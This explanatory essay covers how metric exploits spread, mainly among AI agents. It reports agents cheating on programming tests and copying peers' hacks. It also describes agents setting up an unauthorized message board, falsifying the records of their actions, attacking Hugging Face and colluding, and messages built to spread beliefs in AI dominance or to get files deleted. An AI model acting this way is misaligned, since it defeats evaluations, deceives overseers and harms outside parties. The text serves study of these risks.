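The sixth agent in these chains passed on hacking much more effectively than the original source. Qwen3-235B hacked 87.1% of the time after ten of the sixth agent's programs, compared with 15.6% after ten by the Gemma source. For a fresh Gemini 3.1 Pro agent, the rates were 83.2% and 14.7%. GPT-5.5 stayed at 1.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro is a stronger programmer than the small Gemma model, so the writer's skill, as well as the length of the chain, may partly explain why the hacks were better disguised. Hu and colleagues also derive when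 a small share of hacks should grow or die out along such a chain.

An exploit can also become more common without any other agent adopting it. In another test, a coordinating agent assigned each problem to one of four programmers based on their past work and pass rates. Several of the models that served as coordinator chose the model trained to cheat more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. The cheater got more of the work because its record looked better, much as suppliers that move their dates win more orders.

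### Permission or method?

Vaid offers two explanations for why agents copy an accepted cheat from a shared record. The accepted label may work as permission, or the cheat may simply supply a method that the agent lacked. Similarly, a clerk at another supplier who hears that Alder moves its promised dates and has a perfect rating learns both that the manufacturer tolerates this and how to do it.

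The best evidence that permission matters is that lone agents cheated far more often when they received the acceptance sentence, even though it contained no method. Agents also copied the same cheat more often when it was labeled accepted in the record than when it was labeled rejected or had no label, though most copied it in all three cases. Many cited the acceptance in their written reasoning, but Vaid gives this less weight because such reasoning can leave out what caused a model's behavior.

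Vaid also trained a simple detector to recognize the internal activity in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, that follows when someone tells the model that cheating is allowed. On a scale from 0 for working alone to 1 for explicit permission, agents that saw an accepted cheat scored 0.49, which fits the permission account. But agents that saw the same cheat without labels scored 0.35, with overlapping margins of error, so most of the shift came from seeing the cheat rather than from seeing it accepted.

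In the cleanest test of the method's effect alone, lone agents were shown a working cheat as a piece of code with no author. Cheating rose from 4 of 60 agents to 12 of 60, a real but modest effect. Naming an author whose work the system had accepted didn't raise it further, though it should have if permission mattered as much as the acceptance sentence suggests. Acceptance may matter more when agents believe they are part of a team.

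Other conditions are harder to assign to either explanation. In the planted records, 81 of 84 agents copied the accepted cheat. When Vaid removed the labels, 74 still copied it, and when Vaid removed the acceptance sentence instead, 68 did. Agents kept copying with less sign of approval, which may point to method, but each of these records still had the other sign, and a teammate's cheat by itself suggests that cheating is normal on the team.

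A third explanation is that the agent is mistaken. When it sees the system accept a strange answer, it may conclude that the answer is right and that it has misunderstood the problem. After Vaid added a note to the record that the test was faulty, GPT-4.1's copying rate fell from 86% to 44% and Terra's from 61% to 32%, but Luna's fell only from 95% to 81%. The note may have made the approval look worthless. It may also have corrected an honest mistake, in which case some of the "cheats" by GPT-4.1 and Terra were closer to confusion.

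In one experiment by Hu and colleagues, an agent received four solutions to the same problem, one by a trained cheater and three by honest programmers, and wrote the team's final answer. If an honest solution had passed the tests, almost none of the final answers were hacks. If only the cheater's had passed, Claude Opus 4.7 submitted a hack 42.7% of the time with the Gemma source and 23.1% with the Qwen source, though many other models rarely or never did. The study can't settle whether agents copy one another's exploits, because it never compared how often they copy the same hack with and without a sign that it had passed.

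In Vaid's task, no solution can pass the tests without breaking the rule, so the only passing work an agent sees is a cheat. The very high rates of copying probably depend on this. They are better evidence of what agents do when a metric can't be met honestly than of what they do in everyday programming.

### Why the two studies rank models differently

Vaid and Hu and colleagues report results that suggest opposite answers to whether Anthropic's or OpenAI's models copy cheats more. In Vaid, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never copied a cheat, while OpenAI's Luna nearly always did. In the table from Hu and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.7 was at 84.9% and GPT-5.5 at 0.4% after reading example code.

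These results don't contradict each other, because no model was a target in both studies. Newer Claude models may have become more resistant. Opus 5 hacked much less than the older Opus 4.7 after seeing the same examples, and Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than both. But three models in two different experiments are not enough to establish this, particularly since Opus 5 hacked often when it received feedback.

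The tasks also measured different things:

| | Vaid | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Can honest code pass? | No | Yes, though the problems are hard |
| Do the instructions forbid cheating? | Yes | No |
| Can the agent report a problem instead? | Yes, the instructions invite it | The instructions offer no such option |
| What counts as cheating? | Mostly writing code for particular tests | Three tricks that interfere with the testing software |
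| Can the agent run the tests first? | Yes | Not in the example code test |

A model that follows explicit rules carefully but copies its team's habits when there are no rules would do very well in Vaid's experiments and badly in Hu's. The kind of cheat also matters. Returning a test's expected answer is easy for any programmer, so a model that doesn't do it is probably choosing not to. Interfering with the testing software takes more knowledge, and Hu and colleagues point out that some of their targets may have copied little because they couldn't recognize the trick or make it work. Lack of ability can't explain Claude Opus 5.5's results in Vaid's experiments, since it found the fault and reported it every time.

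Feedback may account for part of the apparent difference between OpenAI's models. Vaid's agents could run the visible tests and see their honest code fail before submitting. In Hu's experiments, GPT-5.5 had similar feedback only in the feedback test, where it began to hack. Nobody has published a fair ranking, which would require running the same models on both tasks, with and without the rule and with and without feedback.

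Both sets of experiments cover only programming, where a test immediately shows whether the code passes. Both papers are preprints, and Vaid's had not been peer reviewed when it appeared. However, Vaid committed to the designs and predictions in writing before running each experiment, which makes it less likely that the main effects were selected from many attempts. Neither paper can show how often a first cheat arises in ordinary use, because Vaid's task made honest success impossible and Hu's sources had been trained on descriptions of the tricks.

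### Can agents talk one another into it?

So far the exploit has spread because agents looked at each other's work. An agent might also argue for its exploit, as people who sell tax shelters do. In the one experiment where Vaid tested this, 53 of 84 agents cheated when the cheater recommended its approach in the team chat, compared with 54 of 84 when it said nothing. The code was already in the record, and the recommendation added little to it.

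Messages can have more effect when they are designed to spread. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas that lead an agent to pass them on to others, to see how far persuasion alone could spread them. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to a belief that AI should dominate humans, but none were exploits of a metric.

In one setting, six agents shared a programming project. The researchers gave one agent a belief and instructions to spread it, and allowed it only to send messages. To find effective instructions, they had a language model rewrite them repeatedly and kept the versions that spread the belief best. An agent counted as converted only if it clearly argued for the belief in its own memory file at the end.

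Harmless beliefs generally spread more easily than harmful ones. The belief in AI dominance spread among agents running Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and a Qwen model, but not among those running Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.4. Some agents that adopted the belief stopped their programming work altogether. The belief spread less easily when it had to pass through one agent to reach the others, as an exploit must to spread widely.

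A second setting tested how far ideas could spread. Two agents met, exchanged messages and then kept no memory of the conversation except what they had written in their files. An agent that had taken up an idea then met a new agent, for up to ten meetings in a row. Many ideas kept spreading but changed. A message about American technological dominance, for instance, turned into a concern for the type of computer system that the agents were running on. The messages that lasted best contained instructions to copy them word for word.

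An exploit may be less likely to decay in this way, because an agent that garbles it fails the test and has a reason to correct the mistake, while an agent that garbles a belief gets no sign of error. In Hu's chains, the explanations for the hack changed a great deal while the hack kept working, which fits this idea. But this is an inference from two very different experiments, and nobody has directly compared the two kinds of message.

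Papadopoulos and colleagues also tried messages that asked agents to take specific actions, from leaving an advertisement for a cryptocurrency to deleting a user's files. All four of the actions they settled on spread from agent to agent. Agents that wrote the message into the file that supplied their standing instructions converted the next agent in 55% of meetings, compared with 17% for agents that wrote it elsewhere, mostly because those agents didn't try to pass it on.

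Resisting persuasion doesn't seem to stop a model from copying exploits. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the models that most firmly refused these messages, often because it identified them as behaving like a computer worm. Yet in Hu's experiments, it copied test-fooling tricks from example code about three-quarters of the time. A demand to spread a message looks more suspicious than a colleague's program that passes its tests.

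The ideas spread best when the agents could edit their own standing instructions and many had nothing else to do. Agents with a programming task were less likely to adopt an idea, and those that did often continued their work without passing it on. A short warning about self-spreading ideas almost completely prevented agents from adopting them. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, their method failed to produce a message that spread through posts alone. On the real Moltbook, they found several attempts to start such a message, but no sign that any had been very successful.

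## What happened when OpenAI's agents shared exploits in 2026?

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated from one another set up a message board without permission and used it to share ways of cheating on a test. In the experiments on copying, by contrast, researchers decided what each agent could see of the others' work. OpenAI has published its own account of the incident, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives an outside one. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. OpenAI let them read the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

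### Tasks that no model had solved

The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can attack software. Each task specifies a weakness in a program, and the agent has to use it to obtain hidden data called a flag. The flag is the metric, because a correct one is supposed to show that the agent got in through the specified weakness.

OpenAI reports that no model had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%). The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be attacked through the named weakness. If both figures are right, models had already produced correct answers for at least about 70 of those, presumably by some other method.

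Agents mostly turned to the message board when they were stuck. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. An agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating. Hundreds of agents were in this position, so a trick that worked on every task was more useful to them than the answer to any single task.

The agents soon found a way to work out the correct flag for any task without attacking the program. But the instructions said that only the named weakness counted, and the agents had read the published paper about ExploitGym. They concluded that the scorer would also check the record of their actions and reject a flag obtained in any other way, and they spent the next few days trying to defeat this check. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include it, so any correct flag would have passed.

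### From a note in May to 1,200 agents in July

The table combines dates from the two accounts. Times are in UTC.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12–13 | During training, an agent leaves a note asking for a missing file. Other agents find such notes and add their own. |
| June 27 | OpenAI staff trace a security alert to agents in an ExploitGym run, which are using an internal service to exchange messages. They decide that the run need not stop. |
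| July 4–6 | Heavy use by agents makes the service fail. OpenAI takes it offline on July 5 and has a rebuilt version running on July 6, without the old messages. |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests. |
| July 8, 23:00 | An agent with an impossible task posts a request for help, the first message on the new main board. |
| July 9, 02:00 | 53 agents have posted 1,188 messages. |
| July 9, 05:00 | 76 agents have posted 1,953 messages. |
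| July 13 | About 1,200 agents have taken part. |

OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt service to 16:01 on July 8, seven hours earlier than the table does. The two accounts probably don't conflict. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agent that founded the main board had discovered that it could write there seven hours before its first message, and had made some test entries. Other agents had started a smaller board by 17:00, but the founder didn't know about it.

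In a summary with the same title as the full investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that agents developed a universal cheat within four hours, but does not say when the four hours began. He most likely counts from the first message on the main board, which would put the discovery at around 03:00 on July 9. According to the full investigation, one agent suggested the method within an hour of that message, and another later confirmed it against a real flag it had obtained.

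Agents on the main board therefore took roughly four hours to find the method and confirm it. The first agents in the investigators' data had started work at about 21:00 on July 7, some 30 hours before the likely time of discovery. Agents on the smaller board also discussed how to work out the flags, but the investigators don't know when, so the idea may predate the main board.

OpenAI also started further groups of agents on July 10 and 11, so not all of the growth to 1,200 agents came from agents drawing one another in. It launched tens of thousands in total. The agents on the board would be 6% of 20,000, and a smaller share of any larger total. OpenAI found that agents were more likely to take part if it allowed them to reason for longer.

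Rebuilding the service had erased the old messages, but the agents' tendency to leave messages for one another remained in the model that most of them ran on. OpenAI trained that model while an earlier board was in use. The company found that agents had occasionally learned during training to communicate through improvised channels, and that training had then rewarded them for it. It believes the habit came from practice with an official tool for teamwork. So although the founder hadn't copied the smaller board, its idea may not have been fully independent, because both boards could have come from the same training.

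### Findings, files and requests

Agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 7 and 13. Wijk and colleagues sorted most of them with simple text-matching rules. Agents shared information or ideas in about 37,400, asked a question or made a request in 19,300, reported results in 6,700 and coordinated work in 3,800. Agents also exchanged at least 5,161 files, mostly compressed bundles.

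Packaging an exploit for reuse could determine whether it spread. Many agents wanted to falsify the records of their actions because they expected the scorer to read those records. At least three seem to have managed this on a small scale before the afternoon of July 9, but few others copied their methods. One of the three stopped running about 22 seconds after it succeeded, probably because the attempt had crashed its system. Then another agent posted a method as a reusable package, and by the end of the day at least 30 agents had falsified something in their records.

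The investigators suggest that the earlier methods didn't catch on because nobody had packaged and advertised them, though they add that their reconstructed times could be wrong. At least 96 of about 1,300 agents, or 7%, falsified part of their record. All the cases Wijk and colleagues found were small tests, and they saw no agent use the technique to pass a task.

Agents' recorded reasoning can show whether they copied a practice or rediscovered it independently, which data on taxpayers or company directors rarely reveal. One example is a more harmless practice, the creation of personal mailboxes on the board. An agent created one on July 9, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent had the same idea. It had apparently not seen the first mailbox, because it wrote that it might introduce a new convention. The practice then began to spread. A later agent looked at another agent's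 mailbox, described it as a new convention and made its own.

Most agents shared what they found even when it didn't help with their own task. Some risked their own chance of passing by running experiments to gather information for the others. Other agents recruited them to run these experiments, preferring those that had almost used up their allowance of computing time or believed they could no longer pass. The recruiters earned no fee, unlike promoters of tax shelters. OpenAI had trained the main model to work with other agents, which may partly explain this behavior, but the investigators didn't study how it arose.

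Agents also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, hoping to find details there of how the test was scored. On July 11 one of them posted a working way in, and about 700 agents took part. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined.

One agent acknowledged that the attack was outside its task but continued: "However task impossible, peers doing it." That fits Vaid's suggestion that agents treat a teammate's cheating as permission, but this doesn't seem to have been the usual reason for joining. Wijk and colleagues had AI agents label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The labels included interest in the scorer for 97 agents and helping other agents for only 21. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely.

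### How much depended on one agent

About ten hours after the main board opened, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing allowance. The founder gave it a file of notes. The new agent then began assigning work to others, mostly on ways to make a flag look legitimate.

It sent hundreds of assignments. Wijk and colleagues estimate that these made up about 20% of all assignments on the board on July 9, about 5% by July 11, and roughly 10% over the periods when it was active. Its indirect influence was greater, because agents passed parts of their assignments on to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, 9 had at some point received work that came from it. Because the sample is small, the share among all agents could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 50%.

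The work was far from centrally directed. Many of the projects had started before the coordinating agent arrived. It didn't start the search that led to Hugging Face and wasn't one of the main organizers of that attack. Its clearest contribution was to revive a project that had nearly died out. On July 9 several agents had tried to collect information about the scorer by leaving something behind that would send it back after they submitted their work. Interest faded until the coordinating agent appointed new leaders and told them to recruit volunteers. Early on July 11, one volunteer's experiment revealed part of how the scorer ran.

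This evidence doesn't show how many agents actually used the exploit to pass. Many stopped at the same moment early on July 12, before they could submit anything, and the investigators didn't carefully study what the others submitted. Knowledge of how to cheat clearly spread, but it is unknown how far this distorted the test scores.

### Pooled answers on a public wiki

Agents also shared answers on a public website, in what seems to be a separate case. collusion.wiki, a site by independent researchers, documents about 18,000 posts by AI agents, most of them on a German-language programming wiki that people had edited only 20 times in a decade. Fortune (2026) reports more than 15,000 edits.

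Judging by the posts, each agent had to look up facts on the web in a series of rounds, usually five. It had plenty of time for the first question. After a long wait, it received the next one and had only about a minute to answer. In one example, the wait lasted 43 and a half minutes and the time limit was 65 seconds. The researchers think the test may have been designed to make agents spend the wait gathering facts they might need.

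The exploit was possible because many agents received the same questions. An agent that learned the next question from somebody who had already faced it could spend the whole wait working on the answer, or copy it. A correct answer within the time limit was then weak evidence of the agent's own research. Shared answers helped only agents with the same questions, whereas the July method worked on any ExploitGym task.

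Agents began posting lists of useful links on May 24. A human moderator cleaned up the pages on June 2, according to a timeline by the blogger Willison. On June 16 agents started messaging one another and pooling answers, and they made about 13,000 edits in the following week. The activity stopped on June 22 and resumed briefly on July 1 and 2.

Much of the rest is inference. The researchers could read what the agents posted but not their private reasoning. They attribute the agents to OpenAI because many chose names that linked them to OpenAI, and because OpenAI's web-reading tool usually visited within minutes of an edit. About 98.5% of the edits on the main wiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, which OpenAI uses, but so do many other companies. The researchers also think OpenAI was running the agents internally, because the agents posted under more than 3,700 self-chosen names over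 six weeks, and activity on that scale would be expensive for an outside customer.

The researchers also infer that OpenAI ended the activity. Visitors from internet addresses registered to the company first appeared on June 21, a day before the posts stopped. The timing suggests a connection but doesn't show what anyone at OpenAI did. The researchers don't know whether the task was part of training or a test, and they believe these agents were distinct from the ones that attacked Hugging Face. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) likewise describes the agents only as "believed to be OpenAI's", and reports that volunteers have since found more sites with similar activity.

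### Limits of the investigations

Anyone can check the wiki posts, because most of the edit history is public, but the July case depends on material that only OpenAI could provide. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at the company and received no payment apart from free use of its models for the analysis. OpenAI limited the inquiry to June 26 through July 13, and nearly all the records they read dated from July 7 or later. They didn't investigate the May notes, and OpenAI could remove confidential details from what they published.

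The three investigators couldn't question the main model, and there were far too many records for them to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, to do most of the reading. These agents made mistakes, some of which the investigators didn't notice for a while, and tended to accept the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The broad counts of messages and participants are more reliable than the explanations of why a particular agent did something.

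OpenAI supplied records of agents that had used the main board, so the investigators, unlike Vaid, had no comparison group of agents that had never seen the cheats. The July records can show that one agent took a method from another, but not how often that agent would have cheated on its own. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, which makes it more likely that several would have had the same idea independently.

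Neither case shows how often this happens in ordinary use. The main model in July was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be unusually persistent and didn't intend to release. GPT-5.6 Sol is a public model, but it ran with reduced safeguards in these tests. OpenAI says that in preliminary trials, agents with the instructions and software of its coding product attacked outside systems less than 1% as often as agents with the simpler test instructions. Those trials measured attacks during ExploitGym, and an agent could still copy another agent's shortcut without attacking anything.

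OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required impossible tasks, long working times and messages from other agents all at once. That may be true of the attack on Hugging Face, but the sharing itself needed less, since the notes in May began when one agent was missing a file.

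## How fast does an exploit spread, and when does the metric stop informing?

How fast an exploit spreads depends on how often people discover it for themselves and how readily they copy it from others. A model from marketing research separates these two influences. Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, assumed that when a consumer first buys a product depends on how many people have already bought it. He tested the model on past sales of eleven kinds of household goods, and it predicted the size and timing of the sales peak well. According to *Diffusion of New Products*, the same pattern has since recurred for many products and services in many countries.

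### A model of adoption

Let *x* be the adoption share, the fraction of potential users who are using the exploit. In each period, it grows at the rate

(*p* + *qx*)(1 − *x*).

The factor 1 − *x* is the share of potential users who haven't adopted the exploit yet. Independent rediscovery is represented by *p*, so if *p* is 0.01, about 1% of the remaining non-users find the exploit for themselves in each period. Copying is represented by *q*, which is multiplied by *x* because people can copy an exploit only if they encounter a user. If *q* is 1 and a tenth of potential users have adopted the exploit, non-users copy it at a rate of about 10% per period. A period can be any length, such as a tax year or one round of work by AI agents.

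With these values, rediscovery matters most at the beginning. Copying contributes as much as rediscovery once 1% of potential users have adopted the exploit, and ten times as much once 10% have. By the time half have adopted it, rediscovery accounts for only about 4 of the 50 percentage points.

To find how long the exploit takes to reach a given share, divide each small increase in *x* by the growth rate and add up the results. This is easier after splitting the fraction in two:

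1/[(*p* + *qx*)(1 − *x*)] = [*q*/(*p* + *qx*) + 1/(1 − *x*)]/(*p* + *q*).

Adding up from zero gives the time to reach a share *x*:

*t* = ln[(1 + *qx*/*p*)/(1 − *x*)]/(*p* + *q*).

At *x* = ½, the expression in square brackets becomes 2 + *q*/*p*, so the time to half adoption is ln(2 + *q*/*p*)/(*p* + *q*). With *q* = 1 and *p* = 0.01, this is ln(102)/1.01, or about 4.6 periods. Without copying, half adoption would take 69 periods.

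Doubling *q* to 2 cuts the time from 4.6 periods to 2.6, but doubling *p* to 0.02 cuts it only to 3.9. Rediscovery mostly affects how soon copying picks up, and after that copying determines how fast the exploit spreads.

Nobody has measured *p* and *q* for a range of exploits. For ordinary products, *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, a set of course notes, gives averages of 0.0007 to 0.03 for *p* and 0.38 to 0.53 for *q*. With those values, half of the eventual adopters have adopted after 5 to 17 periods, which are usually years in studies of this kind. An exploit may spread much faster than a product such as a refrigerator, since it can cost almost nothing to try, or much more slowly if its users keep it secret.

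### How adoption destroys information

Suppose 100 candidates take a test. Twenty of them deserve to pass, and do. The other 80 would fail if they were honest, but a share *x* of them pass by using an exploit. The chance that a candidate who passed deserved to is then

0.2/(0.2 + 0.8*x*).

The table combines this formula with the adoption model, again with *q* = 1 and *p* = 0.01.

| Periods since the start | Adoption share | Chance that a pass is deserved |
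|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.7 | 1% | 96% |
| 2.5 | 10% | 71% |
| 3.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 33% |
| 6.7 | 90% | 22% |

If all 80 used the exploit, everyone would pass. The chance that a passing candidate deserved to pass would then be 20%, the same as for a candidate picked at random, so a pass would give no information.

Much of the loss comes early. The first percentage point of adoption lowers the chance that a pass is deserved by about 4 points, while the last lowers it by less than a fifth of a point. By the time a quarter of the undeserving candidates use the exploit, that chance has fallen by 50 of the 80 points it can lose, because there are so few deserving candidates that 20 exploiters equal their number.

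A pass becomes unreliable even sooner when fewer candidates deserve one, as when only five of the 200 suppliers were never late. If half the candidates deserved to pass, at least half of those who passed would deserve it, even if everyone used the exploit.

The early loss is also hard to see. When 1% of the undeserving use the exploit, the pass rate rises from 20% to 20.8%. In a group of 500 candidates, chance alone typically moves the pass rate by nearly 2 points, so nobody would notice. At 10% adoption the pass rate is 28%, which should stand out, but by then almost three passes in ten are undeserved. An examiner might also take the higher pass rate as a sign of better teaching.

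A failing result stays informative for longer than a passing one. In this example, everyone who fails deserves to, however common the exploit is. At half adoption, the test still rejects 40 of the 80 undeserving candidates. The test may therefore still be useful for screening people out after a pass is no longer a good reason to trust someone.

### When a rare exploit grows or dies out

In the adoption model, nobody ever gives up an exploit, so its share can only grow. AI agents that start each task afresh can return to honest work, so an exploit can die out among them. Hu and colleagues worked out when an exploit grows and when it dies out in a chain of agents, where each agent learns from the previous one's programs that passed the tests.

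Their result uses three quantities:

- *k* is the number of example programs that an agent sees before each attempt.
- *θ* (theta) is the chance that it produces a hack when exactly one of those examples is a hack.
- *u* is the chance that it passes the tests without a hack when none of the examples is one.

When hacks are rare, each step along the chain multiplies their share of the passing programs by about *kθ*/*u*, the propagation factor. A small share of hacks grows if this factor is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

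Suppose 1% of the passing programs are hacks, and the next agent makes 1,000 attempts, each with five passing programs as examples. About 50 attempts will include a hacked example. If *θ* is 0.1, about 5 of those attempts will produce a new hack. If *u* is 0.4, about 400 other attempts will pass, so hacks make up 5 of the 405 new passing programs, or 1.2%. If *u* is 0.8, they make up 5 of 805, or 0.6%.

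The formula gives the same answer. With *k* = 5 and *θ* = 0.1, the factor is 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 for the weaker programmer and 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for the stronger one. After ten steps, hacks that began as 1 in 1,000 passing programs would be about 9 in 1,000 for the weaker programmer and about 1 in 110,000 for the stronger one. The two are equally willing to copy a hack, but the stronger one produces more honest work for the next agent to learn from.

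Hard tasks therefore favor the spread of exploits, because few honest solutions pass and hacks make up more of the work that others see. In Vaid's experiments, *u* was zero because no honest program could pass the faulty test. The formula then has no finite value, since any program that passes exploits the fault. The same was presumably true of the many tasks in OpenAI's July test that agents couldn't solve as instructed.

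The theorem assumes that each agent's examples are a random sample of the previous agent's passing programs. It also assumes that an agent's chance of hacking depends only on how many of those examples are hacks, in the same way for every agent in the chain, and that an agent never hacks without seeing a hack first. *u* includes any pass that uses none of the three tricks the researchers looked for, so some of the "honest" passes may involve other kinds of cheating.

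The result also applies only while hacks are rare. An agent might ignore a trick that appears in one of five examples but copy it when it appears in four of them. An exploit that was already common could then keep growing even with a propagation factor below 1.

Luck also matters when an agent makes few attempts. If it makes 100 attempts and each has a 1% chance of producing a hack, there is a 37% chance that it produces no hacks. The exploit then disappears from the chain, even if its factor is above 1. Hu and colleagues prove that a growing exploit is very likely to survive if each agent makes enough attempts.

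They also estimated the factor for two models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model attempted problems with one hacked and four honest examples, then with five honest ones. The estimate was below 1 in every case except one. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a factor of 3.4 (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 6.3) on hard problems when the hacked example came with comments justifying it. Hacks increased in this model's chains on hard problems and died away in the chains where all the estimates were below 1.

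The agents in the growing chains added those comments themselves, so their readiness to hack changed, whereas the theorem assumes it stays fixed. The first hacks had no justification, and with such examples the factor was below 1. They may have survived because the original source was a model that usually cheated, so hacks were common from the start. That gave later agents time to find a more persuasive way to present the trick. A factor measured when an exploit first appears can therefore underestimate its later spread.

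In a further test, Hu and colleagues mixed correct solutions into the pool of programs from which each agent drew its examples. They calculated that hacks would stop growing once correct solutions made up about 53% of the programs entering the pool. Hacks increased when the researchers added no correct solutions, persisted at 36%, and declined at 53% and 69%. At 69%, all three chains had stopped passing on hacks by the third agent. This is good evidence that correct solutions crowd out an exploit, though the test used one model and only three chains at each level.

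### Copying within hours and seconds

Two cases from digital finance show how fast people can copy an exploit that is public and complete. They are only analogies, because the people involved took money directly instead of gaming a metric. But the earlier exploit did resemble metric gaming, because it got past a check that no longer tested what it was supposed to.

Nomad was a bridge, a service for moving digital assets between blockchains, which are public transaction records shared by many computers. A user locked an asset on one blockchain and received an equivalent token on another. The bridge was supposed to confirm that somebody had approved a message before acting on it. According to Halborn's *The Nomad Bridge Hack*, a software upgrade on June 21, 2022, contained a bug that broke this check. The US Federal Trade Commission says in a legal complaint that the new code was a response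 to a security audit and had not been adequately tested.

Nobody exploited the flaw for almost six weeks, until somebody used it on August 1 to take money from the bridge. Anyone could see the transaction, copy its data, replace the attacker's address with their own and receive money too, without knowing why it worked. Ronghui Gu, who runs the security company CertiK, told The Record that others had repeated the attack within four hours (*'Frenzied mob' steals more than $156 million from crypto platform Nomad*). The FTC puts the total taken at about $186 million, virtually everything the bridge held.

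In the adoption model's terms, *p* was tiny and *q* was enormous. It isn't clear how many people joined in. Blockworks' *Nomad Token Bridge Raided for $190M in ‘Frenzied Free-For-All’* counted about 41 addresses soon afterwards, but researchers at the trading company Coinbase later wrote of "hundreds of copycats" (Malwa, 2022). The early count may have been incomplete, and one person can use several addresses. Some of the copiers were well-meaning hackers who used the same method to rescue at least $37 million, according to CyberScoop's *FTC settles with Illusory Systems in 2022 cryptocurrency hack*.

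Software can copy even faster. On many blockchains, a transaction is visible for a few seconds before it takes effect, and a rival who pays a higher fee can have a copy processed first. *The Blockchain Imitation Game* (Qin, Livshits and colleagues, 2023) presents APE, a program that does this automatically.

Traders had already defended against simple copying by putting their methods in small programs that run only for the owner's address. To get around this, APE runs the original transaction on its own computer and records every decision the trader's program makes. It then runs a copy from a different address to see where the outcome changes. It builds a new version of the program that removes those obstacles and redirects the profit to itself, and sends the copy only after checking that it makes money.

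This took 0.07 seconds on average. New transactions took effect about every 13.3 seconds on Ethereum and every 3 seconds on BNB Smart Chain, the two blockchains in the study. Qin and colleagues tested the program on past transactions from August 2021 to July 2022 and calculated that it could have made $149 million on Ethereum. Simple copying, which only swaps the address, would have made $14 million.

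These profits are hypothetical because the calculation assumes that the copier controls the order of transactions, that nobody has adapted to APE and that no rival is running a similar program. Of 431 million transactions on Ethereum, only about 70,000, or roughly one in 6,000, were worth copying by either method.

APE can't invent an exploit because it needs somebody else's transaction to start from, so its *p* in the model is zero. It can also take the discoverer's profit before the discoverer receives it. If such copying became routine, people would have less reason to look for new exploits, or more reason to use them where nobody could watch.

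### What the measured speeds have in common

The figures from different fields look comparable, but they count different things.

| Case | Measured change | Time taken | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian holding companies | From 1% to 3% of shareholders, then to just over 8% | About a month for each step | People who had adopted, shortly before a deadline |
| Paper mills | Output doubled | 1.5 years | Suspected papers, not the people who bought them |
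| Vaid's agent networks | From 11% to 30% of agents | Three rounds | Agents that cheated on one programming problem |
| OpenAI agents' main message board | From 1 agent to 53, then to 76 | Three hours for each step | Agents that had posted, whether or not they used an exploit |
| Nomad bridge | From one attack to many copies | Four hours | Repeated thefts, with no exact count |
| APE | One copy | 0.07 seconds | Computing time, not spread through a population |

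Much of the difference between AI agents and people in this table comes from how often each group gets a chance to copy, so the table doesn't show that agents are thousands of times more willing to do so. A Norwegian shareholder had one year to move shares into a holding company, and had to register a company to do it. An agent can read a message and try the method within minutes. In the model, both could have the same *q* per opportunity and still differ enormously in *q* per day.

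You can also tell little from a rising curve about why it rises. In Vaid's networks, about 8% of the agents with no cheating neighbor cheated in the first round after the planted cheat. If 8% of the remaining honest agents had started cheating in each later round without copying anyone, and had kept cheating, the share of cheaters would have risen from 11% to about 31% in three rounds. The actual rise was almost exactly the same, so the growth figures alone couldn't have shown that agents copied one another.

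Fitting the adoption model to the last two months of the Norwegian offer would likewise give a value of *q* that is much too high, because people were rushing to meet the deadline.

### Where the smooth curve fails

The adoption model assumes that every non-user is equally likely to come across a user. Szabó and Fáth note in *Evolutionary games on graphs* that individual differences usually average out in large populations, which is why a smooth curve can describe many separate decisions. Their review is mainly about how the pattern of contacts can change the outcome.

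**Clustered networks.** In a close-knit group, most of a user's contacts soon know about the exploit already. In Vaid's clustered networks, each agent had six neighbors on a grid. A cheat that passes only between neighbors can reach at most 6 agents after one round, 18 after two, 36 after three and 60 after four. With random links, each new cheater can bring in up to five agents that haven't seen the cheat. The maximum rises to 6, 36 and 186 agents over the first three rounds, and the fourth could cover the whole network of 256.

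The actual difference was only 8 percentage points, probably because some agents cheated without having seen a cheat, so the exploit had many starting points. Clusters slow an exploit most when agents rarely rediscover it, because each group then has to wait for someone to bring it in from outside.

**Sales campaigns.** A seller can reach new clients at a steady pace, however many people already use the exploit. For a product such as KPMG's BLIPS tax shelter, a better model would have the number of users rise in a straight line while the campaign lasts, and would include copying only if clients tell others about it.

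If a software update gives the exploit to 15% of the undeserving candidates in the earlier example, the chance that a pass is deserved falls from 100% to 63% in one day. An examiner has no slow early phase in which they might notice a few odd results. Another update can also bring the share of undeserving candidates with the exploit back to zero, which never happens in the adoption model.

**Limited appeal.** In the model, everyone who can use an exploit eventually does. But among Norwegians with large enough stakes, take-up leveled off at around 20%. If only 20% of the undeserving candidates in the example would ever use an exploit, the chance that a pass is deserved would fall no lower than 56%, so the test would be much worse than before but not worthless.

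Some exploits yield less as more people use them. In the Nomad attack, every withdrawal left less for everyone else, so the original attackers lost out to the people who copied them. The attack ended when there was almost nothing left to take.

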